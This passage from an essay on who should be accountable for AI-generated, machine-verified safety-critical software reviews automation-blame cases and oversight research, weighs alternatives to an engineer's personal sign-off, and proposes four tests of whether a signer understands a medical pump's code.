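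Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked sensors called Pitot tubes, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots did not recover control. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already recognized the problem with the tubes and begun to replace them. Elish points out that under the certification rules an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can have failed.

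A machine-checked proof could put a signer in a similar position. If the kernel accepted the proof and the trusted base was sound, the code did what the specification required. The agents' supplier can then say that its part worked. Any fault must be in the specification or the assumptions, which the engineer signed for. The record may omit a manager who gave the engineer only two days to check them.

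In a more recent case from the article, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Attention soon turned to the safety driver. The software had failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

Signers have an advantage over pilots and safety drivers, who may have only minutes or seconds to react. A signer can take another week, ask for another test or refuse, but a signer with no time and no power to refuse is in much the same position as a safety driver. Blame also doesn't always fall on the nearest person. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't have known it had malfunctioned, and investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer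 by the time the accidents became public. The article covers only a few well-known accidents, and mostly how people perceived them, so it doesn't show how often signers would be blamed unfairly.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that they depend on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they can't. The policies can then make things worse, because an agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who oversees it. Similarly, a sign-off rule could lead a regulator to accept pump software that nobody has read, and that it would otherwise reject, because an engineer had signed for it.

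Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. Green writes about government decisions, whose overseers have nothing like a proof checker, so signers of verified software may do better. A regulator could test this by planting faults in specifications and measuring how many of them trained signers catch under normal deadlines. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and without one a regulator can only guess how much protection a signature gives.

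### Alternatives to a personal signature

One alternative is to hold the company liable. A company can pay damages, set deadlines and hire enough reviewers, and a signer usually can't. Strict liability for the manufacturer is therefore a good idea whatever the signer does. But on its own it leaves the decision to release with people who may be under pressure to ship. Requiring sign-off as well can help, because a named engineer with a license to protect may refuse a risk that those people would accept.

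Another option is to make the AI supplier answer for the code. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined how the terms of service for AI coding tools divide responsibility between suppliers and developers, and concluded that such policies fit autonomous agents poorly. Suppliers know their models best, and if they had to pay for a fault that recurred across thousands of customers, they would have a strong reason to fix it. But the supplier in this case knew nothing about the hospital's drugs. Blaming it for the 60-second clause would be open to Matthias's objection, because the supplier neither knew about the decision nor controlled it.

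A third proposal is to license the people who build AI. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would require engineers to hold a license before building commercial AI products, to follow technical and ethical standards, and to police their own profession. Engineers who fell below the minimum standard would risk losing their livelihood. Sharma opens with the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced for COVID-19, some in four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in their training or testing and concluded that none were ready for patients. Sharma blames companies that push engineers to cut corners, and hopes that professional duties would give engineers more control. NSPE similarly says in *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet engineering licensure standards.

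Licensing AI engineers might produce better coding agents, but even a very good agent can write correct code for a bad clause. Someone who understands pumps and patients has to judge the clause, and an expert in training AI models may know little about either. Licensing would therefore add a safeguard earlier in the process, but it would not replace the signer.

Finally, the company could publish its evidence and release the software without anyone's personal signature. Most software already reaches users without one. This is more honest than a signature from someone who understood nothing, and it may be enough for a payroll program. But *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026), which reports the views of a panel of experts, warns that it can be hard to trace who is accountable for AI-generated software, a separate problem from whether the code is correct. Releasing a pump without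 a signature would make that problem worse, because no particular person would have the duty to block the release. If nobody understands a dangerous product well enough to sign for it, the company should delay the release until somebody does.

### Testing whether a signer understands enough

An employer, a regulator or a customer can use these four tests to check a signer's understanding before release. The tests follow from the arguments above, but nobody has validated them or set a pass mark.

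**Can the signer predict what the software will do in new cases?** Someone else describes ten situations, and the signer writes down what will happen before anyone runs them. For the pump, these might include a battery change during a dose, a request exactly at the limit, and a sensor cable that comes loose. "It will restart within 60 seconds" is a good answer to the first, even if the signer can't say that the wait will be 50. "The specification doesn't cover that" is also a good answer if true, because it identifies a gap. The worrying result is a confident prediction that is wrong. The situations should be new each time so nobody can rehearse the answers.

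The signer should be able to name each assumption, who confirmed it, and what would happen to a patient if it were false. Notes are fine if the signer wrote them, but an agent could produce a perfect list that the signer has never thought about. For the pump, the signer should be able to say that the 60-second limit depends on which drugs the hospital uses.

**Can the signer say what would change their mind?** The signer might withdraw the signature if a cold pump took 70 seconds to restart, if the hospital added a faster-acting drug, or if a second proof checker rejected the proof. A signer who can't think of any such result is probably not weighing the evidence. It also matters whether anyone has looked for one. Participants who missed the refund fault could have found it by asking what a wrong total would look like and trying to produce one.

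**Can the signer refuse without penalty?** This is mostly a test of the employer. Useful evidence includes how often signers there have refused, what happened to them afterwards, and who can overrule them. A company with 300 releases and no refusals may have excellent software, or it may have signers who are afraid to object. Spatola similarly argues that officials who use AI need a right to override it that works in practice as well as on paper. If managers had told the pump engineer to sign by Friday or lose the job, the engineer might pass the other three tests and still not deserve to take the blame alone.
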